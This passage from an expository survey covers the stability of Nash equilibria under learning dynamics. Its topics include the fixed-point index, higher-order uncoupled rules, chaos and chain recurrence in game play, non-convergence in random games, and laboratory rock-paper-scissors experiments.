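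Du considers rules x′ = f(x) that keep the shares between 0 and 1, stand still at every Nash equilibrium, and satisfy

f(x)ᵀAx ≥ 0,

where A is the payoff matrix. The condition means that, on balance, shares move towards the actions that currently earn more. Replicator dynamics satisfy it. Du calls a Nash equilibrium learnable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one such payoff-improving rule.

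This sign is the fixed-point index. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, introduces it with a smooth function g from the interval [0, 1] to itself. The graph of g starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If it never merely touches the diagonal, it crosses downwards exactly once more than it crosses upwards. A fixed point has index +1 at a downward crossing and −1 at an upward one, so the indices add up to +1. If a state follows x′ = g(x) − x, its equilibria are stable at downward crossings and unstable at upward ones. In more dimensions the index is the sign of a determinant, and the sum is still +1.

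For a symmetric game, first add a constant to make all payoffs positive. The index of a Nash equilibrium that uses k actions is then

(−1)ᵏ⁻¹ × the sign of det A′,

where A′ is the part of A that belongs to those k actions. Du's coordination game pays 2 if the actions match and 1 otherwise, so A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At each pure equilibrium k = 1 and the determinant is 2, so the index is +1. At the even mixture k = 2 and the determinant is 3, so the index is −1. The three indices sum to +1.

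No payoff-improving rule can stabilise that mixture. When more than half the population plays the first action, that action earns more, so its share cannot fall. In general, let B be the matrix that turns a small deviation from a fully mixed equilibrium into differences in payoff, and let D be the linear approximation of the rule. If the equilibrium is exponentially stable, the determinant of D has the sign (−1)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of actions. At an equilibrium of index −1, exponential stability would therefore require D and B to have determinants of opposite sign, which the payoff-improving condition rules out. Demichelis and Ritzberger gave the rigorous version of this argument in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*.

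Du proves the converse, that each equilibrium with index +1 is learnable in a generic symmetric game, meaning almost every one. Josef Hofbauer had stated the theorem for two-player games in 2003 but never published a proof. Du's proof combines a move towards better payoffs with a sideways move that preserves the payoff-improving condition.

### How the sideways move works

In rock-paper-scissors where a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, the even mixture is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, so its index is +1, but replicator dynamics spiral away from it. Let R, P and S be the current payoffs of rock, paper and scissors. Near the mixture, one rule of Du's type changes rock's share at the rate R − P, paper's at R + P − 2S, and scissors' at 2(S − R). These rates sum to zero. Multiplying each rate by its action's payoff and adding gives (R − S)² + (P − S)², which is never negative, so the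 rule is payoff-improving. Its eigenvalues at the mixture are about −3.5 ± 5.5i, so the mixture is asymptotically stable under this rule.

If the game is reversed, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock, the same rule has eigenvalues of about 5.5 ± 3.4i at the mixture, and play moves away from it. Stabilising the mixture in the reversed game requires a sideways move of the opposite sign, so whoever chooses the rule has to know which way the game cycles.

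The qualification "generic" also matters. In a three-action coordination game that pays 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, the even mixture of all three actions has index +1, because k = 3 and det A = 4, but it is not learnable. The population's average payoff xᵀAx never falls under a payoff-improving rule. This average is lowest at the even mixture, so no trajectory that starts elsewhere can converge there.

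Du's theorem implies that almost any small change to the payoffs makes the mixture learnable. However, if the first action earns 1.01 instead of 1 against the second, Du's construction requires a sideways move more than 400 times as strong as the move towards better payoffs. The definition of learnability allows this rule, but few learners would adopt it. Learnability is most informative when an equilibrium lacks it, since an equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every payoff-improving rule.

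Du's result is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's because they restrict different things. Hart and Mas-Colell limit what each player knows but let strategies move in any direction, while Du limits the direction but lets the rule depend on the whole game. Du's population also plays against itself. With separate players, a smooth payoff-improving rule is more constrained. In matching pennies, player 1's better action switches when player 2's probability of heads crosses one half. At exactly one half, the rule must leave player 1's mix unchanged, whatever that mix is, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero again. Only higher-order terms can then bring the players to the equilibrium, as they do under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics.

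### Why static refinements keep unstable mixtures

Game theorists had long tried to discard implausible Nash equilibria without modelling any dynamics. A perfect equilibrium has to survive when players occasionally choose an action by mistake, and a proper equilibrium has to survive when mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are also much rarer. A strategically stable set of equilibria has to survive every small perturbation of this kind.

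Perfection removes the equilibrium that Nash called "an example of instability", where both players choose an action that is worse whenever the opponent errs. But that game depends on an exact tie between payoffs, so it is not generic. According to Du, these refinements remove no equilibria from generic games in normal form, meaning games defined directly by a payoff table. In the coordination game, for example, the even mixture already gives every action positive probability, so allowing for rare mistakes does not rule it out. Requiring index +1, by contrast, removes nearly half of the equilibria. If a generic game has seven, four have index +1 and three have index −1.

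McLennan, on the other hand, rates the index as roughly as restrictive as strategic stability. The two judgements are compatible because payoff ties are common in the payoff tables of multi-stage games, where two plans that differ only after a move nobody makes earn exactly the same. In games with such ties, the static refinements do discard equilibria.

Such games often have whole connected sets of equilibria. Demichelis and Ritzberger show that a connected set can be asymptotically stable under a broad class of evolutionary rules only if its index equals its Euler characteristic, a topological invariant that is 1 for a point and 0 for a circle. If an asymptotically stable set has a nonzero Euler characteristic, it also contains a set that meets the static criterion of strategic stability.

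McLennan uses this mathematics to argue that people will not repeatedly play an equilibrium with index −1. No one had designed an experiment to test this prediction, but McLennan finds substantial support for it in studies of games and markets with several equilibria. The prediction assumes that people adjust their behavior in directions that improve their payoffs.

### Giving the players a memory

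In Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, a player's state is only their current strategy. Three years later, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they showed that uncoupled search procedures can succeed if players experiment at random and remember some past play. Remembering the last two periods is enough to reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists.

Deterministic rules can also use memory. A higher-order rule gives each player extra variables that depend on past payoffs. For example, players can estimate how fast their payoffs are changing and respond to the payoffs they expect γ units of time ahead. Optimistic gradient updates are a discrete-time version of this.

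If the estimate is perfect, an eigenvalue μ of the original rule becomes μ/(1 − γμ). For the three mismatching players under replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues 0.25 ± 0.43i acquire negative real parts when γ exceeds 1. The zero-diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because the memory variables add diagonal entries, which can be negative.

If we multiply all payoffs by k, the condition becomes γ > 1/k. Players who look two units ahead therefore stabilise the equilibrium in the original game, but not when payoffs are less than half as large. Smaller payoffs make play change more slowly, so the change players expect is too small to prevent the original instability.

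Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove both halves of this pattern for games made up of pairwise interactions. Any isolated, fully mixed Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under some higher-order version of gradient play, and that rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. But every such rule fails in some rescaled version of the mismatching game. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extend the positive half to almost all finite games and to replicator dynamics. A version for players who see only their own realised payoffs converges with positive probability. Players can run these rules without knowing one another's payoffs, but in the proof the rule is chosen for a particular game.

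The 2026 paper also shows that some pairs of games share a fully mixed equilibrium that no higher-order rule of a very general kind can make exponentially stable in both games. In one such pair, four players each have a payoff matrix and face one opponent. In the first game, player 1 responds to player 2, player 2 to player 3, player 3 to player 4, and player 4 to player 1. In the second, players 1 and 4 face each other, as do players 2 and 3. The payoff matrices are the same in both games.

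Each player sees only a stream of payoffs and responds to it in the same way regardless of which player causes it. The Jacobians of the two games therefore contain the same blocks, except that the columns for players 2 and 4 are swapped. Toonsi and Shamma assume that each player has an even number of actions, and so an odd number of free probabilities, which means the swap reverses the sign of the determinant. Exponential stability requires the same sign in both games, so it must fail in at least one of them.

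### What a stable memory cannot repair

A memory can be unstable, meaning that its variables grow without limit even when payoffs are constant. Toonsi and Shamma use such a memory to stabilise the even mixture of a two-player, two-action coordination game. They then test player 1's rule alone, with a constant payoff of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Starting with an empty memory, player 1 converges to the second action from every mixed strategy. The rule reaches the equilibrium against its intended partner but fails to learn the better action when payoffs are constant.

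They therefore ask which equilibria players can reach with memories that are stable on their own. A theorem from control theory implies that players cannot do this if the ordinary rule has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues at the equilibrium. For one population under replicator dynamics, the number is odd exactly when the equilibrium has index −1. The theorem does not rule out mixed equilibria of zero-sum games, because their eigenvalues are purely imaginary, or some mixtures in coordination games. Toonsi and Shamma give a three-action example with eigenvalues of about ±1.17 ± 0.20i, where players who respond to expected payoffs converge to the full mixture, but only from a small region around it.

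Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, find a stricter limit for memories that process every action's payoffs in the same way. If replicator dynamics have even one positive real eigenvalue λ at a fully mixed equilibrium, no stable memory of this kind can stabilise it. The proof is short. Without memory, the score of an action is the sum of its past payoffs, and a deviation that grows like eˢᵗ must satisfy λ/s = 1. A memory adds a term g(s), so that the condition becomes

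λ(1/s + g(s)) = 1.

The left side is very large near s = 0 and tends to 0 as s grows. Because the memory is stable, the left side is continuous for positive s, so it equals 1 at some positive s, and a deviation grows at that rate.

Adding memory can also make a stable equilibrium unstable. Abdelraouf and colleagues construct a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which deviations shrink like e^(−0.075t) under plain replicator dynamics but grow like e^(0.05t) after they add a particular stable memory. They prove that a memory can avoid this in every strictly stable game only if its response to an oscillating payoff never leads or lags the payoff by more than a quarter of a cycle.

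These limits assume that every fully mixed Nash equilibrium remains a resting point. Abdelraouf and colleagues show that a rule that gradually discounts old payoffs in its scores has an asymptotically stable resting point in every smooth game. At this point, called a "logit equilibrium", players choose better actions more often but not always. It approximates some Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the fully mixed one. In the Stag Hunt with hares worth 3 and stags worth 4, if each score changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus its current value, the population settles at about 6% stag hunters from every start, far from the mixed Nash equilibrium at 75%.

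### Uniform stability

Some mixed equilibria are much easier to stabilize. So and Ma identify them by asking what happens when players don't know how the others learn. Near a fully mixed equilibrium, a player can raise its own payoff by moving in many directions besides the steepest one, and each of these directions equals the gradient multiplied by some positive-definite matrix. So and Ma therefore let every player choose such a matrix and examine the eigenvalues of the resulting joint dynamics.

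Those eigenvalues always sum to zero, for the same reason that FTRL preserves volume, so the equilibrium is unstable unless they are all purely imaginary. In So and Ma's terminology, the equilibrium is uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every choice of matrices, and locally uniformly stable if this also holds at all nearby strategy profiles.

In a game with two players and two actions each, let u and v be the players' deviations from the equilibrium. The part of each payoff that depends on the player's own deviation is buv for player 1 and cuv for player 2. The eigenvalues are purely imaginary exactly when b and c have opposite signs, in which case a joint deviation that helps one player hurts the other. If b and c have the same sign, the equilibrium is a strict saddle, and both players can gain by deviating together in the right direction.

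So and Ma generalise one direction of this to any number of players. If a fully mixed equilibrium is locally uniformly stable, then no nearby joint deviation makes all players better off, once the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence are removed. This property is a local form of weak Pareto optimality, up to strategic equivalence. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies also gets a bonus of 5 whenever the other shows heads. The bonus doesn't affect learning, so the equilibrium where both flip fair coins remains uniformly stable. But both players would now be better off if they both always showed heads, earning 6 and 4 instead of 2.5 each.

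In their introduction, So and Ma also state the converse, that an equilibrium cannot have this Pareto property unless it is uniformly stable. This is false for three players. The mismatching game's equilibrium has the property but is unstable under replicator dynamics. After the same adjustment, player i gains from a joint deviation only if players i and i + 1 deviate in opposite directions, and three players in a circle cannot all deviate in the opposite direction from the next player.

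To reach a uniformly stable equilibrium, So and Ma use smoothed best responses. In each round, players move a fraction η of the way from their current strategy to a best response softened by a penalty of strength β. The resting point is only an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of order β, so the rule does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's result.

In matching pennies with the entropy penalty, the update multiplies small deviations by 1 − η ± iη/β. The modulus is below 1 when

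η < 2β²/(1 + β²).

With β = 0.1, the step size η must stay below about 0.02, and the best step size halves the deviation about every 140 rounds. With β = 0.01, halving the deviation takes about 14,000 rounds. The halving time grows like 1/β² while the error shrinks like β, so after T rounds the players can be within order T^(−1/2) of a Nash equilibrium.

So and Ma prove this rate for play that starts near a locally uniformly stable equilibrium, provided it is the game's only equilibrium. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, then for some penalties no η makes it stable once β is small enough. The entropy penalty is an example in the coordination game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. At the equilibrium where both players flip fair coins, one multiplier is 1 − η + η/(2β), which exceeds 1 for every η when β is below ½.

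The convergence result extends to partly mixed equilibria if every unused action earns strictly less than the actions in use. One can then delete the unused actions and test the smaller game, because the softened best response gives those actions a probability that goes to zero faster than β.

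## What do learners do when no equilibrium is stable?

When no equilibrium is stable, learners may settle into a repeating cycle, keep returning near earlier states without ever repeating one exactly, or move chaotically. Gradient play can behave in these ways, while gradient flow on a single loss cannot. Mazumdar and colleagues mention two textbook systems that show gradient play can do this even in simple settings.

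The Van der Pol oscillator, which comes from the study of electrical circuits, is

x′ = y, y′ = μ(1 − x²)y − x.

The middle term amplifies the motion while |x| is below 1 and damps it when |x| is above 1. With μ = 1, every trajectory except the one at rest at the origin approaches the same closed loop, called a limit cycle, on which x swings between about −2 and 2 every 6.7 units of time. The system is gradient play if player 1 picks x at cost −xy and player 2 picks y at cost xy − μ(1 − x²)y²/2. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because both players' gradients vanish only at the origin, where y = 0 maximizes player 2's cost.

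The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, is

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − 8z/3.

Three players choose x, y and z to minimize the costs 5x² − 10xy, y²/2 − xy(28 − z) and 4z²/3 − xyz, respectively. Each cost is an upward-opening parabola in the player's own variable, so each player has a single best response to the others, where its own gradient is zero. The game has three strict Nash equilibria, at the origin and at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), and all three are unstable. From a random start, the players' choices loop around one of the outer equilibria a few times, cross over to the other, and keep switching at irregular intervals forever.

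This motion is chaotic, meaning that it stays bounded but small differences grow exponentially. If two trajectories start a millionth apart, the distance between them grows about tenfold every 2.5 units of time, so after about 18 units one can't be used to predict the other.

Recurrent trajectories, which keep returning arbitrarily close to their starting point, are more orderly. Suppose two players play two copies of the zero-sum game xy at once, with the second copy √2 times as strong. The players' strategies circle in each copy, but because √2 is irrational, the two copies never complete a whole number of turns at the same moment. They come close when the first has made 12 turns and the second 16.97, and closer when the first has made 29 and the second 41.01. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy et al., 2025) shows that replicator dynamics in symmetric zero-sum games reduce to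 coupled oscillators that return in this way.

### Why two variables allow so little

The Lorenz game needs three players because chaos in continuous time needs at least three variables. In the plane, chaos is impossible because trajectories can't cross. If a trajectory returns close to a point it visited before, a short line joining the two points forms a closed curve with the stretch of trajectory between the visits. The trajectory can't cross its own past, and all motion near the line passes through it in the same direction, so the trajectory stays on one side of the curve from then on. Each later crossing of the line must then lie further along it in the same direction, so the crossings converge and the trajectory approaches a closed loop.

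By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in a planar system with finitely many equilibria approaches an equilibrium, a cycle, or a ring of equilibria joined by trajectories. Rock-paper-scissors in one population is planar because two of the three strategy shares determine the third. If losing lowers the payoff more than winning raises it, the population spirals out under replicator dynamics towards the edge of the state space, which is a ring of three equilibria (pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors) and the trajectories joining them.

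The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem covers two players with two actions each, but not two players with three actions each, who have four free probabilities between them. It also doesn't cover discrete time, because an update can jump over a curve that a continuous trajectory couldn't cross. This is why gradient descent with large steps can be chaotic even with one parameter.

### Chain recurrence and Conley's theorem

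In higher dimensions a trajectory's limit can be very complicated, and mathematicians spent decades looking for a notion of cycle that would make such limits easier to describe. In the 1970s Charles Conley found one by allowing small errors. A state is chain recurrent if it can get back to itself by repeatedly following the dynamics for a while and then jumping a tiny distance. This must be possible however small the jumps have to be and however long the minimum time between them. Without a minimum time, small jumps could cancel the motion, and every state would qualify. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares the jumps to a computer's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to make a trajectory look like a cycle.

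In the system r′ = r(1 − r), θ′ = 1 − cos θ, the equilibrium on the circle r = 1 attracts nearby trajectories but is unstable. Any other state on the circle moves round towards the equilibrium and never passes it, so it never returns to its starting point by itself. One small jump across the equilibrium sends it on another lap, so every state on the circle is chain recurrent. In the two-valley system, a state between 0 and 1 moves a definite distance to the right in any given time, and smaller jumps can't bring it back. Only the equilibria −1, 0 and 1 are chain recurrent in that system.

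Conley's theorem applies to any continuous dynamics on a closed and bounded state space. Group the chain recurrent states into components, so that two states belong together if chains of this kind lead from each to the other. Then there is a continuous function V on the state space that

- falls strictly along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set;
- is constant on each component, with a different value on each.

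V is a generalised Lyapunov function: an ordinary one has its minimum at a single equilibrium, but V can be constant along a cycle or throughout a chaotic region. Every system therefore splits into a recurrent part, which every trajectory approaches, and a part where V decreases along trajectories. In the two-valley system the loss is nearly such a function, but it equals −¼ at both valley bottoms, so V must be slightly lower at one of them.

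### Recurrence as a prediction of play

In 2018 Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed the chain recurrent set as an alternative to Nash equilibrium for predicting how a game is played. Its advantages are that it exists for every continuous learning rule, every trajectory of play approaches it, and its definition allows for small errors. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues argue more generally that when each learner's best choice depends on what the others currently do, the prediction should be a motion rather than a point.

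The prediction has three limitations. It depends on the learning rule as well as the game, so the payoffs alone don't determine it. It includes unstable equilibria, such as 0 in the two-valley system, which a learner almost never approaches. It can also rule nothing out. In matching pennies under replicator dynamics, tiny jumps lead from each closed orbit to the next, so every strategy profile is chain recurrent and V is constant.

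The chain recurrent set can also change abruptly when the dynamics change slightly. For the oscillator x′ = y + μx, y′ = −x + μy, every state is chain recurrent when μ = 0, but only the origin is when μ = −0.01. Milionis and colleagues conclude that the chain recurrent set is the wrong tool for games, because learning rules are only rough models of behaviour. They prefer the coarser Morse decomposition, a list of invariant sets ordered so that every trajectory outside them leads from an earlier set to a later one.

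### A game whose Nash equilibria cannot attract everything

Milionis and colleagues use chain recurrence to ask whether any learning rule could make Nash equilibrium the right prediction in every game. The rules they consider may use every player's payoffs, unlike the uncoupled rules of Hart and Mas-Colell, but must be continuous, deterministic and memoryless. Their counterexample is a two-player game from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which each player has three actions. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

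| Player 1 \ Player 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game is degenerate because it has many ties. If both players choose A, player 2 earns just as much from C and can shift to it gradually without leaving Nash equilibrium. Once player 2 plays only C, player 1 earns −1 from both A and B and can shift to B. Four more such shifts lead back to the start. The Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop through (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A).

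No dynamics can make this loop both stable and attractive from every starting point. Milionis and colleagues prove this with an algebraic tool, the Conley index, but the idea can be explained geometrically. The space of strategy profiles has no holes, so we can stretch a disc across the loop. Suppose every point of the disc follows the dynamics. If the loop were stable and attracted every starting point, the whole disc would eventually lie inside a thin tube around the loop. Its rim, which started on the loop, would still go once round the tube. But a curve that goes once round a tube can't be the rim of a disc inside the tube, just as a rubber band threaded round the inside of a hollow ring can't shrink to a point.

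Milionis and colleagues prove that the chain recurrent set can never coincide with the set of Nash equilibria. This is weaker than their summary, which says that any dynamics must have starting points that do not end up at a Nash equilibrium. The two sets can differ even if every start converges to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players always head straight for (A, A), at a speed proportional to how much they could still gain by deviating. Every start then converges to some Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is at rest. But if both players choose B and each shifts very slightly towards A, they travel all the way to (A, A), and are far from the loop of Nash equilibria for most of the way. The loop is therefore unstable, even though every start converges to it. Tiny jumps along the loop lead back from (A, A) to (B, B), so the points on the players' path are chain recurrent without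 being Nash equilibria.

The same obstacle remains for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria form a thickened loop up to at least ε = 0.09, and the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. While the hole remains, no dynamics has exactly the approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent set. If ε is well below 0.09, this also holds for every game with nearly the same payoffs, so the obstacle doesn't depend on exact ties.

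Non-degenerate games, which lack such ties, do admit the convergence that is impossible in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. They have finitely many Nash equilibria, all isolated. If the players head for one of these equilibria at a speed proportional to their possible gains from deviating, no connected loop of equilibria leads back, so the chain recurrent set is exactly the set of Nash equilibria. This construction also works for non-degenerate games near the Kohlberg–Mertens game, where the players then reach an exact Nash equilibrium from every start. But no dynamics for those nearby games can have exactly the set of approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent set.

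This rule requires first finding a Nash equilibrium to head for, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable. The rule is also a poor model of learning, because it ignores the players' incentives along the way. In Nash's coordination game, if the target is the first action, even a tiny perturbation from the strict equilibrium on the second action makes the players move to the first, although each initially loses by moving.

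### How common is non-convergence?

Constructed examples don't show how often learning fails to settle, so several groups have estimated this by drawing games at random. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 actions each and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. The correlation Γ between the players' payoffs sets how competitive the game is, from −1 for zero-sum games to 0 for unrelated payoffs.

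Their players use a version of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that experimental economists fit to human choices. Each action has a score, which loses a fraction α of its value every round and gains the action's current expected payoff. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × score). When α = 0, the players remember everything and follow a form of replicator dynamics. Forgetting acts as friction of strength α/β, like the penalty that makes zero-sum learners converge, so the resting points are softened versions of Nash equilibria.

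Learning settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly. When the players' payoffs were nearly unrelated and their memories were long, it usually ended in limit cycles or chaos. The most complicated chaos appeared at a payoff correlation of Γ ≈ −0.6. In one run, the probability of an action fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods when it was played often. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, because chaos with so many degrees of freedom leaves no pattern that a cleverer player could extract from past play. Parameters fitted to laboratory data lie near or inside the chaotic region, but those data come mostly from much smaller games.

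More players make matters worse. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated games with 2, 3, 4 and 5 players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. Memory forced the cut in actions, since a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion payoffs. For infinitely many actions and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that p players settle at a single resting point only if

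α/β > √(e(p − 1)).

The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. Two players in a zero-sum game settle with any amount of forgetting, but three or more need a minimum amount. With five players and only four actions each, the calculated unstable region was too large.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, used best replies to anticipate when learning will fail to converge, without simulating any learning. Two players take turns, each switching to the best reply to the other's last action, and play ends either at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a cycle. In a random two-by-two game the chance of a cycle is one in eight. With 30 actions each and unrelated payoffs, 84% of games contain at least one cycle and 36% have no pure Nash equilibrium. Competition makes cycles more common. With ten actions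 each and negatively correlated payoffs (Γ = −0.7), only 2.7% of games are free of cycles.

To test whether cycles matter for other learners, Pangallo and colleagues drew 1,000 games with 20 actions and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each. They used the share of actions in a game's best-reply attractors that belong to cycles to predict how often learning fails to converge. This measure explained more than 75% of the weighted variation for every rule. It predicts averages over many games, not the outcome of a single game. Fictitious play, where players best-respond to the opponent's average past play, failed less often than predicted because it can converge to mixed equilibria.

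These figures agree well with an exact calculation. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that, for two players with m actions each, best replies reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability about √(π/m) when m is large. At m = 30 this is 32%, close to the roughly 30% that Pangallo and colleagues counted.

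With three or more players, whether best replies converge depends on the order of moves. If players take turns in a fixed order, the share of random games where best replies converge tends to zero as the game grows. If the next player is chosen at random, the share tends to one among games that have a pure Nash equilibrium. In one example with three players and two actions each, players moving in the order 1, 2, 3 cycle through the same four action profiles forever, while a random order eventually breaks the cycle and leads to the equilibrium.

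*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) explains why randomness helps so much. It calls a game connected if a sequence of best replies can lead from any profile that is not a pure Nash equilibrium to every pure Nash equilibrium. Among games with a pure Nash equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players, provided each player has few actions relative to that number. In a connected game, players who switch to a best reply with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeat their last action, reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1. This rule is uncoupled, so the games behind the impossibility results for uncoupled rules are rare in this setting.

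The finding doesn't contradict the chaos that Sanders and colleagues found, because their learners adjust probabilities smoothly and can't make random jumps. It also doesn't establish how long learners take to reach an equilibrium. A game with 20 players and two actions each has about a million pure profiles and, on average, one pure Nash equilibrium. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium for the rule to find. If the number of players stays fixed and the number of actions grows, a positive share of games with a pure equilibrium remain disconnected.

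All these frequencies are for games with random payoffs. Pangallo and colleagues recall Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, although many real ones have lasted a long time. Markets and auctions may likewise differ from random games in ways that favour convergence, but that has to be tested empirically.

### People in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test stability directly by comparing two games that share a Nash equilibrium that is stable in one and unstable in the other. Nash equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in both games, while learning theory predicts a difference. Learning theory also predicts average play in the unstable game. If players best-respond to recent play, they approach a triangular limit cycle called the Shapley polygon, after Lloyd Shapley. Their average position along it is the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP.

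In Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), *Testing the TASP*, people played rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, "Dumb". In the unstable game a win pays 120, a tie 90 and a loss 0. In the stable game a win pays 150, a tie 60 and a loss 0. In both, Dumb pays 90 against the other three actions and 0 against itself, and the other three pay 20 against Dumb. In each game's only Nash equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time. The TASP of the unstable game gives Dumb no weight, so the frequency of Dumb makes it easy to tell the two predictions apart.

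If people choose too randomly, even the unstable game's equilibrium becomes stable in a slightly shifted form, which complicates the test. Higher pay should make choices more precise, so the experiment ran both games at two pay rates, one 2.5 times the other. In each of 12 sessions, 12 people met in random pairs for at least 80 rounds. With high pay in the unstable game, they chose Dumb less often and stayed further from the Nash equilibrium than in the other three conditions, but Dumb never came close to disappearing. The averages fitted the TASP only slightly better than the Nash equilibrium, and there was no evidence of cycles.

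Discrete rounds and random pairs may hide cycles, so Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, let groups of eight people adjust their strategies almost continuously. Each played against the average of the group and chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what every mixture would currently earn. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against each of the three are the rows of these matrices:

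- unstable game: (60, 0, 66), (72, 60, 30), (0, 72, 60);
- stable game: (36, 24, 66), (96, 36, 30), (24, 96, 36).

Both games have the same single Nash equilibrium, (¼, ¼, ½), with a payoff of 48, and in the stable game it is an evolutionarily stable strategy. A third game modified the unstable one so that its cycles should run clockwise instead of anticlockwise. People played the first two games under four ways of adjusting their strategies, two almost continuous and two in nine-second rounds. They played the third game only under the slower of the two almost continuous ways. Each of these nine combinations appeared in six of the 11 sessions, and every session had 25 three-minute periods.

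When strategies could move only slowly, taking ten seconds to cross the triangle, the groups cycled clearly, completing about a dozen laps in a typical period. They cycled in the predicted direction, including in the reversed game, and the cycles were consistently wider in the unstable games. In a typical period of the stable game, many laps stayed within 0.1 of the equilibrium, though a few reached 0.2.

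Stability therefore ranked the games correctly, but people did not come to rest even in the stable game. In theory, cycles in that game die out, but in the laboratory they settled at a roughly constant size. One possible reason is that people adjusted in steps above a critical size, which, as in gradient descent, prevents convergence even to a stable equilibrium. Cycles were more erratic when strategies could change instantly. The original analysis found weak cycles or none when people moved in nine-second rounds, but a later re-analysis of the same data found significant cycles there too.

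Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, and closer still to the TASP in the games where the two differ. The difference is small. In the unstable game, the TASP is about (0.24, 0.31, 0.45), and play on the cycle would yield an average payoff of about 51 instead of 48. Nash equilibrium predicted average frequencies well even where it was unstable, but it was a poor predictor of what the group would do next.

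Other experiments fit the same pattern. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy ran 30 sessions in which groups of eight played 100 rounds. The payoff was −1 for a loss and 0.1, 1 or 3 for a win. People stayed further from the equilibrium than chance alone would explain only when the payoff for a win was 0.1, which makes the equilibrium unstable. In Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, people acted as competing sellers in a market whose Nash equilibrium is a spread of prices. Their prices were close to that spread where learning theory predicts a stable equilibrium, and skewed higher where it predicts an unstable one.
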